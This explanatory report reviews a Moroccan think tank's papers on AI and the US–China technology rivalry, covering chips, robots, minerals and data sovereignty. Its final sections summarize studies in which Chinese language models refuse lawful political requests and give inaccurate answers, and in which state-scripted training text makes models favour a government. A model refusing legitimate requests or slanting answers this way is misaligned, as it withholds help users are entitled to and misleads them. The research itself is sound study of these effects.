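# The Policy Center for the New South on AI and the US–China Technology Rivalry

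## The center and the background to its AI papers

The Policy Center for the New South is a think tank in Rabat, Morocco. It publishes on economics, public policy and international relations, mostly concerning Morocco and the rest of Africa. Several of its fellows now write about the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, and they all ask how it affects other countries. "New South" is the center's own term for the developing countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. It refers to largely the same countries as "Global South" but stresses that they act for themselves. In its statement of purpose, the center calls for a South that "defines its own narratives and mental maps".

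Karim El Aynaoui, the center's executive president, gave a more practical version of this in May 2026, when he welcomed a conference of think tanks to Rabat. According to On Think Tanks' summary of the speech, *Rebalancing narratives and nurturing talent* (2026), he said that outsiders still shape many of the stories told about Africa, and that those stories have material effects, including on foreign investment.

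### OCP, the university and independence

The center opened in 2014 as the OCP Policy Center. OCP, Morocco's phosphate company, is the world's largest exporter of phosphate rock. The Moroccan state holds 94.12 percent of it, according to *OCP PG (IFC-51794)*, an entry in the Early Warning System's database of projects that development banks finance. In a press release of December 8, 2018, the Policy Center for the New South (2018) announced its present name, a new legal status as an association and a stronger partnership with Mohammed VI Polytechnic University. The center hoped to offer "a new, autonomous framework" for understanding the international system. In 2021 the Moroccan authorities recognized it as an association of public utility.

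The center kept its ties to OCP after the name change. OCP wholly owns the university through the OCP Foundation, according to *OCP SA*, a project description from MIGA, the World Bank Group's investment insurer. The center's postal address is on the university's Rabat campus. El Aynaoui, who runs the center, is also executive vice-president of the university, advises OCP's chief executive and sits on the board of the OCP Foundation, according to *Karim El Aynaoui*, a biography from Bruegel, the Brussels economics institute. A more recent biography, FERDI's *Karim El Aynaoui*, also lists the university post and the advisory role.

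The center's funding is harder to establish. The center "is supported by the OCP Foundation", according to World Policy Conference's *Policy Center*, a profile from the years when the center used its old name. The profile is good evidence for the early years but weak evidence for today, and it gives no amount. The center's current statement of purpose names no funder.

The same profile describes the center's work as "independent policy research", and the Euro-Mediterranean Economists Association (2025), a partner organization, uses similar wording. *Policy Center for the New South*, an entry in On Think Tanks' directory of think tanks, lists "No affiliation" under institutional ties, where an earlier version listed "Independent". The directory's editors worked partly from information supplied by the center. Both labels are hard to reconcile with the center's campus address and a president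 who also helps run the university, unless "affiliation" means only a legal parent body.

The tie probably matters less for the papers on AI than it would for papers on fertilizer or Moroccan farm policy. OCP sells phosphates and has no obvious stake in whether American or Chinese firms lead in AI. The university's interest is more direct. MIGA describes a new campus near Rabat that is to house a Moroccan International Center of Artificial Intelligence, and such institutions would gain if African governments spent more on AI training and research, as some of the center's authors advise. This is a reason to read that advice with some care, though it is not evidence that anyone has steered it. The center's briefs carry the notice "All opinions expressed in this publication are those of the author", and the authors disagree with one another, which would be unlikely if they had to follow an official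 position.

### What the center publishes, and who writes on AI

The center produced 235 publications in 2025, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The largest groups were 77 policy briefs, 65 opinions and 40 policy papers; research papers, journal articles, books and reports made up the rest. An opinion is a short commentary. A policy brief makes one argument in perhaps ten or fifteen pages, and a policy paper is usually longer. The research papers come closest to academic economics. For example, Hinh T. Dinh and Cuong Le Van used a dynamic model to study how American "reciprocal tariffs" affect developing economies.

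The main papers on AI and the rivalry are briefs and policy papers, and the two described here collected no new data. *The New South as a Frontline of the U.S.-China Technological Rivalry* (Canuto, 2026) draws on seventeen listed works, six of them Canuto's own earlier writings, and takes charts from Goldman Sachs, Bruegel and the *Financial Times*. *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (Tran, 2026) uses national data laws, a Stanford ranking of countries and a World Economic Forum report, and includes no tests of AI models. The figures in these papers are therefore only as reliable as the banks, institutes and newspapers they came from. The fellows contribute the argument by choosing which facts to compare and drawing inferences from them.

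Two of the four main authors, Otaviano Canuto and Hung Q. Tran, are senior fellows at the center. Canuto, who is based in Washington, has been a vice president of the World Bank, an executive director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a deputy minister in Brazil's finance ministry. He writes about whether the United States or China is better placed to put AI to use. Tran is a former deputy director at the IMF and also holds a nonresident post at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He writes about what happens when countries wall off their data.

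Rim Berahab, a senior economist at the Policy Center for the New South, writes on energy. Berahab's *The Energy Economics of Artificial Intelligence in a Fractured Global System* (2025) covers AI's demand for electricity and the dependencies that come with it. Marcus Vinícius de Freitas, a senior fellow there, wrote the center's *Digital Sovereignty and Data Colonialism* (2025). Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to govern the data, networks and software its society depends on. Data colonialism is the thesis that foreign firms extract data from poorer countries much as colonial powers extracted raw materials.

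The center says it wants to give the floor to experts from the South. Its fellows as a group fit that description, but they don't share a single southern outlook. Canuto and Tran come from the international financial institutions and write as economists there do, about supply chains, investment and standards, while De Freitas writes in terms of colonial history.

### From regulation and jobs to geopolitics

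The Policy Center for the New South compiled a special file on AI when governments met in Paris for the February 2025 AI summit. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists nine publications, and none of their titles mentions the United States or China. They cover energy, growth, regulation, the 2024 elections, the use of AI in government, and skills and the Moroccan labor market. Canuto wrote one on AI's effect on the economy and another, with two co-authors, on its unexpected effects in public administration.

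Two people named in that file had already written about AI in Africa for the center. Abdessalam Saad Jaldi, a specialist in international relations, wrote on the technology's economic opportunities and legal challenges on the continent. He also teaches digital law at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, according to Chatham House's *Abdessalam Jaldi*. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2024), the economist Fahd Azaroual found that African countries were very unevenly prepared for AI and called for more spending on digital infrastructure, training and research.

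The center's emphasis shifted in the autumn of 2025. On October 3 it published Berahab's paper on energy and a paper by de Freitas (2025) calling for a "Digital Bandung", a reference to the 1955 conference of Asian and African states in Indonesia. In November it published *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Policy Center for the New South, 2025), on "technological colonialism". Briefs by Canuto and Tran followed in February 2026, and in May Sorge and Canuto (2026) turned Canuto's brief into a podcast, *The New South as a Frontline of the U.S.-China Technological Rivalry*. The center's June 2026 newsletter has a section headed "AI and Geopolitics", which includes work by Tran, Canuto and Berahab, as well as Mohamed Benabid's work on disinformation in Africa.

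The center still covers its older subjects. The same newsletter opens with the future of work, announces a book on robots and employment in Morocco, and gives a whole section to AI and democracy. The center's interest in the rivalry also predates 2025. Canuto wrote about the trade war in 2019 and about semiconductors and clean energy in 2023. The center seems to have treated the rivalry first as a matter of trade and industry, and only later as one of AI. El Aynaoui describes a similar shift in the introduction to the annual report, writing that the rivalry "appears to be evolving into a confrontation between new military-technological powers" and that artificial intelligence is among the areas in which states now assert sovereignty and influence.

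### The rivalry in brief

Developers build a large AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialized chips, often for weeks or months. Serving the finished model to users also takes chips. *Compute* is the usual word for these chips and the data centers that house and power them. Tran, following the World Economic Forum, places compute in the infrastructure layer of the "AI stack", above electricity, raw materials and semiconductors and below data, models and applications. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

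Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. If the developer publishes them, the model is an *open-weight model*, which anyone with enough compute can download, run and adapt. Otherwise, users must buy access and can lose it. Many writers, including Canuto, call open-weight models "open source", though the developer may well keep the training data private.

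*Export controls* are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or other technology abroad. They act on compute. A government can stop chips at the border, but it can do very little about model weights that people all over the world have already downloaded.

Canuto dates the start of the confrontation to narrower measures in 2019, when the first Trump administration restricted Huawei and ZTE's access to markets and technology. Both companies are Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. Canuto interprets the restrictions as notice to China that it had climbed most of the technology ladder through globalization but would have to climb the rest alone.

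In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from restricting sales to named companies to restricting a whole class of goods. It required licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment Chinese factories would need to make their own. A Chinese laboratory using weaker chips needs more chips, electricity and time for the same training run. Canuto judges that these controls slowed China at the frontier without halting it, and in some cases gave it a stronger reason to develop domestic alternatives.

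The World Economic Forum's *AI geopolitics and data centres in the age of technological rivalry* (2025) describes American allies in Europe and Asia as under pressure to choose sides or split their supply chains, though few are comfortable with a full break with China, which is both a market and a supplier for them. The United States coordinates chip policy with Japan, Taiwan and South Korea through the "Chip 4" group, while China builds ties with partners through its Digital Silk Road.

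The United States and China reached a truce in October 2025. China wanted advanced semiconductors from the United States, which wanted the critical minerals and rare earths that China refines. Canuto describes the result as a temporary easing. The truce concerned trade measures and did not slow work on AI. *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the US and China* (2026), a Goldman Sachs essay that first appeared in *TIME* in February, likewise reports that both governments had relaxed controls on semiconductors and rare earths while the technology race was accelerating.

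In his brief of that month, Canuto describes American companies as selling access to closed models and Chinese companies as spreading cheap open ones. This is still broadly right in late 2026. The strongest publicly released models are American and come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three companies Canuto names as keeping tight control over their most advanced work. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. One well-known family is Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot.

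Not all Chinese models are open. Alibaba had published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in 2025 it released a larger one, Qwen3-Max, without them. If a country built its public services on an open model and the company then kept the next one closed, the country could still run the old model as it aged, but would have no free successor to it.

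## Canuto's case that deployment will decide the rivalry

Canuto first compared the two countries' positions in *A Tale of Two Technology Wars*, a November 2023 brief from the Policy Center for the New South. He wrote that the United States was "clearly winning" in semiconductors, because it and its allies held all the basic components of the supply chain for the best chips, but that China was ahead in clean energy and refined most of the minerals used in it.

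Canuto was still uneasy about the American controls. In 2017, as an executive director of the World Bank, he had visited a Gaza neighborhood that flooded with sewage in heavy rain. The Israeli military had blocked the pipes for a drainage project because they might also have a military use. Canuto argued that governments can stretch "dual use" to cover almost any good, and outsiders can't check the claim because the evidence is secret. He also raised the possibility that the chip controls had little to do with security and were meant to hold back China's economy.

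By February 2026 Canuto was treating the two contests as one. He now gives the United States and its allies only "a modest overall advantage" in semiconductors. In 2023 he expected the Inflation Reduction Act to put at least $400 billion into American clean energy, but he no longer counts it as an American advantage because President Trump unwound it. AI, which he discussed in 2023 mainly as a reason for wanting chips, is now a central subject. He has also added electricity supply as an area of competition, and there too he favors China.

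### The argument

Canuto starts with how China grew rich. Globalization gave Chinese firms access to foreign technology, but they also did what he calls "homework" by building the local skills needed to adapt and improve it. When the United States began to cut off that access, China invested heavily in replacements. Canuto thinks the controls sped up some of these, presumably because Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could no longer buy abroad.

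The last step matters most for AI. A new technology adds little to an economy until factories, vehicles and power grids use it, and a "good-enough" version will do for many of these uses. China's scale and state coordination suit it to deployment. Canuto therefore expects the outcome to depend less on breakthroughs alone than on how well each country combines technology, industrial policy and energy.

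He relies on commentators for this step, including the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang and the *Financial Times* writer Tej Parikh. He takes the "electric tech stack" from the economics blogger Noah Smith. This is the idea that the industries making electric cars, batteries, drones, phones and robots help one another grow. A supplier that makes motors or batteries for one industry can sell them more cheaply to the next. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, provides some evidence for this. It cites an estimate that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

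### Chips and AI models

Canuto's evidence on innovation in chips and AI consists largely of patents. Counts of filings are a poor measure of quality, so he also draws on *Radical novelties in critical technologies and spillovers*, a Bruegel working paper by García-Herrero, Krystyanczuk and Schindowski (2025). They used language models to find the most original patents from China, the United States and the European Union in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. A patent is a "radical novelty" if no earlier patent resembles it and at least five later patents repeat it, which excludes unusual ideas that others did not take up.

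A summary of this research, Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025), puts the United States first in AI and semiconductors from 2019 to 2023, with China second. The details fit Canuto's division of labor fairly well. American inventors led in machine learning and chip design. Chinese inventors had 55 percent of the radical novelties in AI for drones and 65 percent in the chip fields closest to production, such as stacking memory in layers. China seemed to have taken the lead in semiconductors by the end of the period, though the comparison leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies work closely with American ones.

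Canuto sees less Chinese progress in chips than the Bruegel researchers do. Citing his own 2023 brief, he places it mostly in assembly and packaging, while they also find it in fabrication. However, patents don't show that a factory can make the product at scale, and the researchers name lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, as a remaining obstacle. The patent measure is also limited because the data stop in 2023, AI companies keep many of their advances secret, and a Chinese idea may reach the required five repetitions more easily because Chinese firms file so many patents.

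The same data give a rough test of export controls. Chinese inventors follow up a novel Western AI patent within about six months. They take about twice as long with American chip patents, which Bruegel connects to the controls. But chips could equally be slower to copy because testing an idea takes a factory. Mark Kennedy, who directs a New York University program on strategic competition, thinks the controls have not been "especially significant" in stopping China, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Mark Kennedy on the Four Arenas of the US-China Tech Race*. Canuto takes more of a middle position, that the controls slowed China without halting it. Smuggling makes their effect even harder to judge, because a good Chinese model trained on smuggled American chips shows that enforcement failed but reveals very little about Chinese hardware.

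After four years of broad chip controls, the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the American frontier. Canuto's evidence that other countries are adopting these models is thin. He cites only a January 2026 *Financial Times* article in which Microsoft warns that China is winning the AI race outside the West. Microsoft sells AI in those markets and has an interest in getting Washington's attention on the subject. Canuto gives no adoption figures, and reliable ones would be hard to get because anyone can run a copy of an open model without telling its developer.

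### Robots

Canuto writes that China has adopted industrial robots "at a scale twelve times that of the U.S.", citing a December 2025 Goldman Sachs report that includes an interview with Kennedy. The Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of the interview says the lead is twelvefold "when adjusted for income", a condition Canuto does not mention.

The number appears to come from *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023), by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington. In 2021 China had 322 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 18 percent more than the United States, which had 274. ITIF then estimated how many robots each country should have at its wage level, since a robot pays for itself sooner where it replaces expensive labor. China had about eight times the expected number and the United States 0.7 times. The twelvefold gap is the ratio of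 those two figures, allowing for rounding. It measures how far Chinese factories have gone beyond what wages alone would justify, which ITIF attributes to government policy, including generous subsidies.

China still leads on volume in newer figures that are not adjusted for wages. Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, against almost 38,500 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That ratio of about nine to one is the relevant figure for an argument about scale, but the United States has more robots per worker. The Federation counts 307 per 10,000 manufacturing employees there, while Grant-Chapman and colleagues give 166 for China in 2024. China's density is very unlikely to have halved since 2021 while its factories were buying more robots than the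 rest of the world combined, so the later figure probably rests on a larger count of Chinese workers.

These figures are also doubtful evidence about AI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, points out that most robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines built for a single purpose. They are evidence that China automates quickly, which makes it plausible that it will adopt AI quickly too, but they are not AI in use. Grant-Chapman and colleagues offer a better argument for Canuto's view than he does. Companies cannot scrape the data for training a robot's movements from the internet, so they have to collect it from machines at work. Deploying robots would therefore improve the technology itself, and Chinese companies have the most machines at work.

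### Solar panels, minerals and the truce

Clean energy is Canuto's strongest precedent. American laboratories still excel at research in the field, but Chinese firms drove most of the 90 percent fall in the cost of solar power over a decade and now hold 75 to 95 percent of each segment of the industry. He repeats that range from 2023, and it is still accurate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts China's share of capacity at about 85 percent across the solar supply chain and 95 percent for wafers, the silicon slices used to make cells, according to pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026). The IEA expects China's share of finished modules to fall from 80 percent in 2024 to somewhat over 70 percent in 2030.

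Wind power is an exception. Most of the ten largest turbine makers are Chinese, but they sell mainly at home because turbines need on-site installation and maintenance, which Chinese firms find difficult to provide abroad. Success in deploying a technology at home doesn't guarantee success abroad, and AI systems that need local staff, languages and support might run into the same problem.

Canuto puts China's share of rare earth processing at more than 85 percent. According to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, China's share is above 90 percent for the rare earths used in magnets and almost 95 percent for permanent magnets.

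American imports of rare earth compounds and metals were worth only about $165 million in 2025, as estimated by Johnston (2026) in *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey summary. They give China leverage because manufacturers can't finish some products without them. In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths. Tensions over American tariffs and chip policy triggered the move, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Critical Raw Materials Predicament*, and manufacturers abroad soon faced disruption. In October China added five more elements. After the truce it suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April ones, while issuing general licenses to selected exporters. Canuto concludes that American vulnerability was a key reason Washington was willing to compromise on chips. The sequence of events is consistent with his conclusion, but the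 only source he cites for the motive is an earlier article of his own.

This leverage may be weaker the next time China uses it. Refining became more concentrated for most minerals in 2025, but the IEA names rare earths as the notable exception. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) that processing outside China is growing from a small base. Johnston estimates that US output of compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025.

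Canuto makes one clear mistake about minerals when he writes that China has 72 percent of the world's natural graphite reserves and 66 percent of its rare earth reserves. Reserves are deposits that companies could profitably mine today, while production is the amount they mine in a year. The table compares his figures with shares calculated from the tonnages in Johnston and in Stewart (2026), *Graphite (Natural)*, another Geological Survey summary.

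| Mineral | Canuto's figure for reserves | China's share of reserves | China's share of 2025 mine production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural graphite | 72% | 32% | about 80% |
| Rare earths | 66% | under 52% | 69% |

Both of his figures are much closer to China's share of production than to its share of reserves. He gave the same percentages in 2023, from a Bruegel paper, without the word "reserves", so he probably introduced the error when he reworked the text. The error matters for a think tank that writes for developing countries. Brazil holds about a quarter of the world's known rare earth reserves and a similar share of its graphite, but it mined only 2,000 tons of rare earths in 2025. China's hold on these minerals comes much more from mining and refining, which other countries could take up, than from geology.

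### Does the frontier still decide?

The truce fits poorly with Canuto's thesis. Beijing used its best bargaining tool to get better chips, so it evidently values frontier hardware highly. It would have had little reason to use the tool that way if good-enough chips were sufficient.

Deployment also requires compute, because every answer a model gives takes chip time. A country short of advanced chips might train an adequate model and then struggle to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. As the best models improve, older ones may also become inadequate for some uses. An older model may be fine for translating documents, but a bank defending its network against attackers who use a newer model needs a comparable one. And if the best models help to build their successors, a lead of a few months could widen. Canuto's own source, Bruegel, also supports this argument. It finds the United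 States strongest in the design and software fields whose advances spread furthest into other technologies.

Canuto has a reasonable answer to part of this. A buyer who can wait a few months gets much of the capability at a lower price. Solar power shows that a country can lead in research and still lose the industry, because manufacturers learn by producing in volume.

The comparison with solar works less well for open-weight models, though. A country has to return to the manufacturer for more panels, but it can keep running a downloaded Chinese model without China's help. Wide adoption therefore gives Beijing far less leverage than magnets do. If China gains lasting leverage through AI, it will more likely come from the equipment and service contracts sold along with the models.

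One problem is that Canuto never defines what it would mean to win. Frontier models seem more likely to decide contests in cybersecurity and scientific research, while deployment seems more likely to decide who sells cars and machinery. Kennedy expects no outright winner and thinks the United States may still lead in developing technology and China in installing it around the world. Canuto's conclusion is more cautious than his opening. It describes two "divergent but competing paths", which is close to Kennedy's view. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the claim that deployment will decide the rivalry.

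Canuto's account resembles Kennedy's because he takes his opening map of the race from the Kennedy interview in Goldman Sachs' report *The US-China Tech Race*. He also takes the contrast between a "hybrid and fragmented" American industrial policy and a "holistic" Chinese one from that report. The bank's web page for the report includes the question of what investment opportunities the rivalry provides. Goldman Sachs warns on its podcast with Kennedy and the consultant Paul Triolo that the views may not be its own. Canuto names Kennedy when he lists the four arenas, but he credits the robot figure only to "Goldman Sachs (2025)", which makes one interviewee's remark look like the bank's research. A brief can fairly draw on interviews and newspaper columns, but qualifications get lost along the way, as happened with the robot figure.

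### The New South in the brief

Despite its title, the brief gives the New South three short paragraphs near the end. In the first, Canuto describes a Chinese initiative to "digitize countries of the South" by selling bundles of infrastructure, services and data-access contracts. This could let China control networks and data flows across much of the world while it adapts its models to local markets. He names no country that has signed such a contract and cites no source for the claim, although this part of his argument bears most directly on the center's readers.

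Canuto then turns to the Gulf and the wider Middle East, where energy is plentiful. Washington and Beijing both want partnerships there in data centers and energy supply, and the United States asks for guarantees that sensitive technology won't reach China. Gulf governments have bargaining power, but Canuto doesn't discuss how they use it. Words such as "frontline" and "terrain" present these countries as ground that others fight over, even though the center insists that they act for themselves.

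The third idea is "powershoring", the economist Jorge Arbache's term for moving energy-intensive industries to countries, such as Brazil, that offer clean, secure and cheap energy. The logic is that metal and fertilizer are far easier to ship across an ocean than electricity. Canuto hopes the rivalry over data centers won't take up all such opportunities. He doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a data center can use as much power as a large factory while employing few people and buying little from local suppliers.

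He had more practical advice for developing countries in 2023. In a Policy Center for the New South brief that year, he urged the United States and Europe to form partnerships with mineral-rich countries that included local refining, so that those countries could move up the value chain. The 2026 brief omits that proposal, and Chinese companies have meanwhile begun to do something similar. One appears to have opened a plant in Central Java that purifies graphite for batteries, and Stewart reports that others are developing or considering such plants in Malaysia, Oman and Morocco.

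## Who should control data: two papers that pull apart

In an October 2025 paper for the Policy Center for the New South, Marcus Vinícius de Freitas argues that developing countries should take control of their data and build industries on it. His argument is much like Canuto's in 2023 that mineral-rich countries should refine what they mine instead of exporting it raw. Four months after de Freitas's paper, Hung Q. Tran warned in a brief for the same center that national control of data could bring AI systems into conflict with one another.

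### Data as a raw material

De Freitas describes a process with four steps. People in Africa, Latin America and Asia produce data whenever they search, post or pay with a phone. The data travels over cables and servers that mostly belong to foreign companies. These companies process it with algorithms trained largely on data from richer countries. They then sell the results, and most of the profit goes to shareholders in places such as California.

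De Freitas takes the term "data colonialism" from a 2019 book by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. The European development policy think tank ECDPM (2023) uses it to describe foreign firms extracting data from marginalized communities without their knowledge or consent. Asking for consent would solve that problem, but not De Freitas's broader complaint, because the profits would still leave the country.

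He explains the losses with dependency theory, which economists such as Raúl Prebisch developed in the mid-twentieth century. In this theory, poor countries stay poor because they export raw materials to rich ones and buy back finished goods at higher prices. De Freitas treats data as a raw material, like copper or coffee. To explain why companies want it, he uses Shoshana Zuboff's idea of "surveillance capitalism," in which companies collect more data than a service needs and use the surplus to predict and steer what people do. This happens in rich countries too, but de Freitas argues that countries with weak regulators are more exposed.

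The comparison with raw materials is flawed because a country that exports data can keep a copy, unlike one that exports copper. De Freitas partly acknowledges this when he writes that data gains its value through processing. If so, the main thing poorer countries lack is the means to process data, which keeping it at home would not provide. He also gives no estimate of how much money leaves these countries.

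One of his main figures is also unreliable. He first writes that about 80 percent of internet traffic between African countries passes through Europe, and later that 80 percent of all African traffic is routed and stored overseas. These are very different claims, but he cites the same pages of a 2019 United Nations report for both.

### Who built the success stories

De Freitas cites Kenya's M-Pesa as one of several signs that countries can do better. The service, which the operator Safaricom launched in 2007, lets people send money by phone without a bank account, and he praises it for bypassing financial networks that the North dominates. But the British company Vodafone developed M-Pesa with help from British aid, and its group has long been a major shareholder in Safaricom. M-Pesa is therefore weak evidence for local ownership, though it is good evidence that a service designed around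 local needs can succeed in Africa.

Brazil's PIX fits his thesis much better. The central bank built this instant payment system, launched it in 2020 and still runs it. It is free for individuals, has more than 140 million users and makes Brazil less dependent on international card networks. The central bank could also require large banks to join, which private start-ups can't do.

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is a mixed case because India controls the system and its rules, while American companies deal with many of the users and see much of their data. The National Payments Corporation of India, which Indian banks own, launched UPI in 2016, but most customers use it through two apps, Google Pay and PhonePe. Walmart acquired PhonePe in 2018 when it bought the Indian retailer Flipkart.

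South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), inspired by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people rights over their data and sets conditions for sending it abroad. The law doesn't move servers or profits to South Africa, and de Freitas concedes that many states lack the money and expertise to enforce such laws against large foreign companies.

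None of these four cases involves training an AI model. A central bank that can run a payment system may still not be able to afford the compute to train a competitive model.

### Remedies and a second Bandung

De Freitas proposes regional data centers and cloud services, better digital education, AI training datasets that represent southern languages and cultures, and coordinated taxes on large technology companies. He also wants indigenous peoples and other communities to have collective rights over data about their knowledge and territories, so that nobody could take it without their informed consent.

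The community rights De Freitas recommends may conflict with the state control he also recommends, because a government that controls data and networks can use that control against its own citizens. In 2021 Nigeria's government suspended Twitter for seven months after the company deleted a tweet by the president. De Freitas presents this as a clash between a platform and national sovereignty, though he notes that the ban severely restricted expression and commerce.

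De Freitas's last proposal is a "Digital Bandung", a meeting to agree on principles for digital justice. It would resemble the 1955 conference in Bandung, where 29 governments, many of them newly independent, asserted their autonomy from the Western and Soviet blocs. Musavuli (2025), in *Digital Bandung*, also called for such a meeting after a trade agreement between the United States and Malaysia, which he took as a sign that powerful countries were writing the digital rules for others. The Hamburg political scientist Schneider makes a similar proposal in *Building a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement* and would include Europe as a partner.

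China attended in 1955, but de Freitas doesn't say whether it should attend again or whether it is now one of the powers to resist. He lists Chinese companies among those that dominate the digital economy, yet he calls China's "cyber sovereignty", meaning state control of digital space, a model for the Global South. He also rejects a "Balkanized internet" divided by national firewalls, although China has the best-known one. De Freitas, a visiting professor at China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing, doesn't address the contradiction.

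### From data rules to antagonistic AI

Tran begins by noting that governments regulate data for different reasons. The European Union wants to protect privacy, so the GDPR gives people rights over their personal data and restricts its transfer abroad. China wants to protect the Communist Party's control of information, so it censors what comes in, vets what goes out and requires generative AI to respect "core socialist values". The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and the Trump administration regards fact-checking as censorship. Few people dispute that these rules are diverging. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* also describes data-transfer laws as becoming more inward-looking and growing further apart.

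Tran expects the different rules to produce different, even contradictory, bodies of data. A model trained only on data approved by one country would reproduce that country's view of the world, while a model trained on everything would contain the contradictions. He thinks cleaning the data could not remove differences that governments had introduced on purpose. As officials, soldiers and voters came to rely on such models, mistrust between countries would grow. In the worst case, biased advice to military commanders could start a conflict nobody wanted. Countries without their own models would have to choose an American or a Chinese system, which could pull public opinion toward one side and make non-alignment harder to defend.

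The argument that rules shape data is much stronger for China than for Europe. The GDPR limits how companies use personal information, but it doesn't dictate what newspapers write about Taiwan. A model trained without Europeans' medical records would be less accurate about European patients, but that gap wouldn't make its output hostile to anyone. Tran treats privacy law and censorship as two sources of the same fragmentation, but only censorship changes which political claims people can read.

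Tran offers no list of proposals. He comes closest to a recommendation when he praises India's "balanced approach", which combines privacy rules with large domestic datasets. One Indian program has linked 780 million medical records to digital health identities, and another lets people share financial data, with their consent, across 2.2 billion bank accounts. But Tran also reports that India's 2023 data protection law requires data localization, the storage of data inside the country, which is one of the practices he warns about.

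### How differently the models answer

Several research teams have asked Chinese and Western models the same political questions. Some of them did so before Tran's brief appeared. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8 percent. DeepSeek, the newest Chinese model tested, refused about 36 percent of the time. It gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

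Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used much newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of refusal rates, because a merely cautious model would refuse all versions about equally.

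Their broader comparison of Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The gap between political and other harmful requests was 18.4 points larger for Chinese models, but with so few models, a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.243). The difference disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

The differences also depend heavily on the topic. *Echoes of Power* (2025) compared DeepSeek and ChatGPT on the same geopolitical questions. DeepSeek blocked 12 of them, mainly on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with 50 accurate claims critical of China. Ten of the models complied almost as often as they did with harmless political claims. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages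 and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to each provider's home audience.

### Training data or censorship?

Politics can enter a model through the text it first learns from, the later tuning that teaches it how to respond, or the filters that block questions and answers once the service is running. Tran's argument is about the initial text.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for his argument in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched a large open collection of Chinese web text and found that 1.64 percent of the documents closely matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share was almost 24 percent.

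They then gave Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After only 6,400 government-scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect. The researchers gave every version the same later tuning, so the experiment isolates the effect of the training data.

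Commercial models show the same pattern. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China without knowing the original language of each answer. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the main tests on current models and found the effect persists. Across 38 countries, the less free the press, the more favorably models described the government in the local language compared with English (a correlation of −0.89).

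These results support Tran's view of the power of training data but complicate his remedy, to the extent that he offers one. The American models picked up Chinese state media from the open web, even though nobody had restricted their access to other data. State outlets tend to keep their articles free while many independent publishers charge for theirs, so a fully open internet might spread official views even further.

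Training data explains much less about refusals. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese training text affected refusals. But this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. That gap narrowed on less sensitive subjects. China's rules are a likely cause of the gap. Since 2023 they have required companies to restrict political content and pass a security assessment before releasing many AI services, and 611 services had registered by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

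The pattern of refusals supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models resist helping people organize more than they resist criticism of the government, even when people want to demonstrate in support of it. Earlier researchers found that Chinese censors also worry most about collective action. The models can distinguish criticism from organizing when asked to classify requests, so an inability to tell them apart is unlikely to explain the pattern. Still, the experiment can't show whether the behavior came from training data, tuning or filters.

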